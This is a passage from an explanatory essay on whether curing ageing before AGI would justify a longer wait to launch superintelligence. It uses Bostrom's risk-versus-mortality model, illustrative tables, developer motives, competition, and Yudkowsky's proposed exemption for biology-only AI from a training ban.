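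Bostrom's analysis also suggests that Amodei's extra year would do more good after AGI exists than before. In the earlier illustration, where the risk starts at 20%, a year of work before AGI lowers the risk by two percentage points and prevents about 170 million expected deaths, while a year spent studying the finished system lowers it by 14 points and prevents well over a billion. Either year would save more people than the roughly 50 million who would die before the cure arrived. But companies may be unable to pause at the later stage if competition becomes fiercer as they get close to AGI.

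## Whether curing ageing first would justify waiting longer for superintelligence

If researchers cured ageing first, far fewer people would die while waiting for a safer launch of superintelligence. Some people conclude that ageing research can also reduce the danger from AI.

### Nothing to lose

A person who expects to die of old age in 30 years would lose those 30 years if superintelligence killed everyone, but might gain centuries if it went well. If the people building AI think like this, warnings about extinction will have little effect on them, and appeals to future generations won't help if they care mainly about themselves and people they know. After a cure for ageing, they would have centuries to lose and less to gain from superintelligence.

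Advocates of curing ageing first want people who are already suited to biology to work on ageing, in case nobody learns to make superintelligence safe in time. They don't ask AI safety researchers to retrain as biologists. They also expect a cure to affect politicians and voters, who might take the risk of early death more seriously once death was no longer inevitable. The boldest version of the proposal is to achieve full age reversal in humans before AGI, on the guess that curing ageing is easier than making superintelligence safe at the first attempt.

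The advocates have raised three objections to their own case:

- It may prove too much. Ordinary medical research also lengthens life, yet few people would call cancer research a form of AI safety work.
- It is premature, because nobody has established that AI developers want longer lives more than they want money, fame or discoveries.
- It could do harm. Longer careers might help the people who make AI more powerful more than those who make it safe, and a success against ageing might encourage developers to go faster.

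The first objection is weaker than it looks, because curing cancer would add only a few years to the average life, while reversing ageing could add centuries. But it is fair to ask why ageing research should succeed when a huge drug industry has made slow progress.

Campaigning for life extension without delivering it might also backfire by giving people more reason to hurry superintelligence. That reason is strongest if they believe that ageing is curable, that they will die without a cure, and that superintelligence is their best hope of one. In the earlier calculations based on Bostrom's model, raising the chance that superintelligence brings a cure from 1% to 50% shortened the best wait from 22 years to 10.

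### How a lower death rate changes the wait

The table applies the waiting rule from Bostrom's model to show how much a cure could matter. It uses his main example, in which the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and changes only the yearly chance of dying before the launch. The figures are illustrative.

| Yearly chance of dying before the launch | Launch when risk reaches | Best wait |
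|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's assumption) | 19% | 9 years |
| 2% (a fifth lower) | 15% | 11 years |
| 1.25% (half) | 10% | 15 years |
| 0.25% (a tenth) | 1.7% | 32 years |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 50 years |

If the death rate fell tenfold, the best choice would be to wait 32 years and accept a risk of under 2%. About 8% of people would die during that wait, compared with 21% during a nine-year wait at the higher death rate. A drug that cut deaths by a fifth, which would be a great success for the treatments now in trials, would add less than two years to the best wait.

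Most of this effect arises because people would lose little by waiting. If the only choice were to launch now or never, people with a life expectancy of 400 years would still gain on average from launching at any risk below 71%. That limit is lower than the 97% for people with 40 years left, but it still allows a high risk.

If medicine alone lowered the death rate to the level expected from superintelligence, a launch would add no years of life, so under the rule it would never be justified. Bostrom points out that launching could still be worthwhile, without an extremely long delay, if superintelligence made life much better, people cared less about the distant future and safety kept improving.

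A cure for ageing also wouldn't protect anyone from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. In a reply to readers, Bostrom wrote that existing people would favour a much slower pace if they could become safe individually and collectively. If such disasters added 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of dying, and a successful superintelligence would prevent them, the 32-year wait would shrink to about 20 years.

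Readers also suggested cryonics, which means freezing bodies or brains after death in the hope of reviving them later. If everyone used it and it had a 50% chance of working, it would roughly halve the effective death rate, which would justify waiting about 15 years. Bostrom thinks today's methods may already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up.

### A cure that people can see coming

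People could change their plans before the death rate falls. Bostrom imagines that everyone becomes confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because five years at the ordinary death rate and 45 at a tenth of it would result in roughly as many deaths as nine and a half ordinary years.

The next table shows how soon the cure would have to arrive. It uses the same example and assumes that the death rate is certain to fall tenfold on the date given. These figures are also illustrative.

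| Death rate falls tenfold | Best launch date | Risk at launch | Expected further years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | Year 32 | 1.7% | 1,160 |
| In 10 years | Year 32 | 1.7% | 1,040 |
| In 15 years | Year 32 | 1.7% | 930 |
| In 20 years, or never | Year 9 | 19% | 910 |

The best launch date becomes abruptly earlier once the cure is more than about 16 years away, because too many people would die waiting for it. If people could find out only in year 15 whether the cure worked, they would need to think it at least 62% likely to work to justify waiting that long.

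A foreseeable cure for ageing would give people of different ages different interests in when superintelligence is launched. If the cure were certain to arrive in ten years, a 60-year-old would benefit much more from waiting for it. But a 75-year-old has only a 59% chance of living that long. On the earlier survival figures, they could expect about 810 more years if the launch came after four and a half years, and about 780 if they waited for the cure and then for a safe launch. Bostrom adds that people who would die just before a cure become especially unfortunate by comparison. A society that gives priority to the worst off would therefore have a reason to launch earlier for their sake.

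It would be hard to justify that much confidence in advance, given how long it takes to confirm that a treatment slows human ageing.

### Why Bostrom's pauses lengthen less

Bostrom finds a smaller effect in his more detailed model, which allows for a burst of safety progress once AGI exists. He supposes the death rate drops to about 0.07% a year when AGI becomes available, and asks how long developers should then pause before launching it. The table gives some of the pauses he reports. The starting risk is the risk of launching AGI today, if that were possible.

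| AGI becomes available | Starting risk | Ordinary death rate, 3% discount rate | Low death rate, 3% discount rate | Low death rate, 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| Now | 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| Now | 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 33.8 years |
| In 10 years | 50% | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 6.3 years |
| In 20 years | 50% | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

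At a 3% discount rate, the fall in deaths has a limited effect because discounting accounts for more than half of the loss from delay. Each year of waiting reduces the value of life after the launch by about 5.5%, with 2.5 points from deaths and 3 from discounting. Nearly eliminating the deaths still leaves an annual loss of 3.1%. At a 1.5% discount rate, it reduces the annual loss from 4% to 1.6%.

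The last column differs from the first in both the death rate and the discount rate, so the cure doesn't account for the whole difference. Bostrom gives no figures for the ordinary death rate with a 1.5% discount rate. An illustrative run of his model for that case gives a pause of about a year and a half in the second row, so the lower death rate explains nearly all of the increase to 14.9 years.

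The pauses are also short because most safety progress comes early. In the second row, the risk falls from 50% to 26% in the first 1.3 years. It is still 20% after 6.3 years and 17% after 14.9, because by then it is falling by only 2% a year. The simpler rule gives a wait of 32 years because it has no discounting and assumes the risk keeps falling by 10% a year. So the benefit of a long wait depends on whether safety research still makes progress decades from now.

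The bottom row weakens the case for curing ageing first. Ordinary research is most likely to succeed if AGI is decades away, but in that case the risk has already fallen from 50% to 18% before AGI arrives, and a cure lengthens the pause by only a few months. However, these figures assume that the date of AGI is fixed. A cure would have a larger effect if it also made people willing to slow the approach to AGI.

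Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall if they change sharply around the arrival of AGI. Near-AGI systems could help people make biological weapons or start wars well before any new drugs reached most patients. If the death rate doubled, the pause in the first row would shrink from 1.3 years to about seven months.

Some readers complain that he never estimates the chance of curing ageing without superintelligence, although he says such a cure could push the launch date back considerably. The omission matters most for younger people, who are the most likely to live to see such a cure.

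### Whether fear of death drives AI developers

A cure would make developers more cautious only if fear of death is part of why they hurry. Leaders of AI companies do seem to care about longer lives. Amodei hopes that AI will double the human lifespan, and Altman has invested heavily in ageing research. Some enthusiasts for ageing research expect AI to save them and dismiss worries about its safety, but most of them don't build AI.

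None of this shows that fear of death determines how fast developers build superintelligence. Critics of this theory say there is no evidence for it and that humanity doesn't prioritise ageing research. One proponent concedes the lack of evidence, but says people hide their wish to live much longer because the subject is taboo. That might be true, but it would make the theory hard to test. A confidential survey could ask developers how much risk they would accept now, and how much if they expected to live for centuries.

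The developers' age also counts against the theory. At the death rates used earlier, a 40-year-old who cared only about living longer, and who thought the risk started at 10% and fell by a tenth each year, should wait about 13 years. Even if the risk started at 2%, the best wait would be about five years, so fear of their own death doesn't easily explain why people of that age compete to be months ahead. They may be thinking of their parents, believe the risk is even lower, or doubt that waiting would reduce it. Money, status and scientific curiosity are simpler explanations.

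Amodei's call for a slowdown also counts against the theory. At least one developer with a strong interest in longer life became more cautious because of the danger itself, even though ageing had not been cured.

### Competition, careers and time

Competition might prevent developers from waiting even if they wanted to. A company that expects a rival to launch anyway gains little safety by stopping, even if its staff expect to live much longer. If five companies could each build superintelligence, and a cure for ageing gave each an independent 80% chance of agreeing to wait, the chance that all five would agree would be about 33%.

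A cure could still make an agreement between governments easier to reach, because political leaders are often old. Donald Trump turned 80 in 2026 and Xi Jinping turned 73. A treatment that made them young again would lengthen the delay in superintelligence that would be best for them personally, and by far more than it would for a 30-year-old engineer.

A long wait could also be unfair, because it would be good for everyone only if the cure reached almost everybody. A cure that reached only the people who decide could still influence their decision. Bostrom notes that it would be hard for expensive treatments to have a worldwide effect. If only the rich could afford the cure, they might support a delay of decades while everyone else went on dying at the usual rate.

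The worry about longer careers is less serious. A 35-year-old AI researcher would probably work for another 30 years without any cure, so longer lives would make little difference to the number of researchers during that time. If AI had taken over most research by the end of it, human careers would matter even less. The worry that success against ageing would encourage AI developers is harder to dismiss, because someone who sees no danger in AI could treat that success as proof that faster AI would bring even more progress.

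The cure would also have to come before AGI. Advocates accept that the plan would not help if AGI arrives within about ten years. On the earlier assumption that no cure is possible for a decade, the chance of curing ageing first is 6% if the median wait for AGI is six years, and 37% if it is 24 years.

Suppose that ageing research went twice as fast after those ten years. The chance of curing ageing first would rise to about 10% if AGI is near and 50% if it is further away. Suppose also that a cure had a 30% chance of leading to a long wait, and that the wait cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%. The faster research would then lower the overall risk by about 0.2 percentage points if AGI is near and 0.6 if it is further away. Even a 0.2-point reduction would prevent about 16 million expected deaths. But by the earlier guess, doubling the pace would take ten times the funding for the whole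 field. The same money might do more good if spent directly on AI safety.

### Stopping general AI but not medical AI

Another proposal is to stop developing general AI while allowing specialised AI for medicine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of shutting down advanced AI development, considered this in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, including those by governments and armies. If he could write any law he liked, he might allow one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on internet text or to the point where it began to talk or plan. He would drop this exception if it complicated the ban.

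Others like the idea for political reasons. A ban that still allowed AI to work on cancer and ageing might win support from people who would reject a complete ban, and it would partly answer the objection that delay condemns the old and sick. Supporters accept that this medical research could also help somebody build general AI, but think the risk may be worth taking if the exemption makes a pause possible.

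AlphaFold would probably fit Yudkowsky's exception, as would the models that ranked chemicals by their chance of killing senescent cells. These systems can find targets and design molecules, but people must still decide what to study, run the experiments and test the results in patients.

The exception would rule out much of what makes AI promising for biology. OpenAI used a general language model to build GPT-4b micro, which redesigned the reprogramming proteins. Anthropic used general models to design proteins and to search DNA for new enzyme systems. Amodei's tenfold speed-up depends on a "virtual biologist" that plans its own experiments, which the exception expressly forbids. Some critics of general AI think specialised tools would be enough for the medical breakthroughs people want, but at least one ageing researcher thinks nobody now alive has a realistic chance of reaching 200 without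 AGI.

Their disagreement matters a great deal to a 30-year-old. The earlier estimates of the median wait for longevity escape velocity were 34 years with the help forecasters expect from AI, and about 69 years without it. Without medical progress in the meantime, a 30-year-old has an 89% chance of living another 34 years and about a 3% chance of living another 69. Allowing specialised AI would presumably put the wait between 34 and 69 years. Either wait is far too long for a 75-year-old.

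The exception would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors might measure how much computing power a company uses, but they would also have to check what data it trains on and what the finished system can do. Planning is difficult to define, since a program that chooses the next experiment for a laboratory robot already does a simple form of it. Data centres built for biology could later train general AI. Biology is also a risky field to exempt, because a system that designs treatments might also help design a dangerous virus. Bostrom lists new and more lethal biological weapons among the dangers of specialised AI.

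Developers could instead use a finished AGI for medical work during a pause, before deploying it fully. That would allow the planning that Yudkowsky's exception forbids, and would give Bostrom another reason to prefer a late pause to an early one. But someone would first have to build the system that the ban is meant to prevent, and then keep it under control while it ran experiments.
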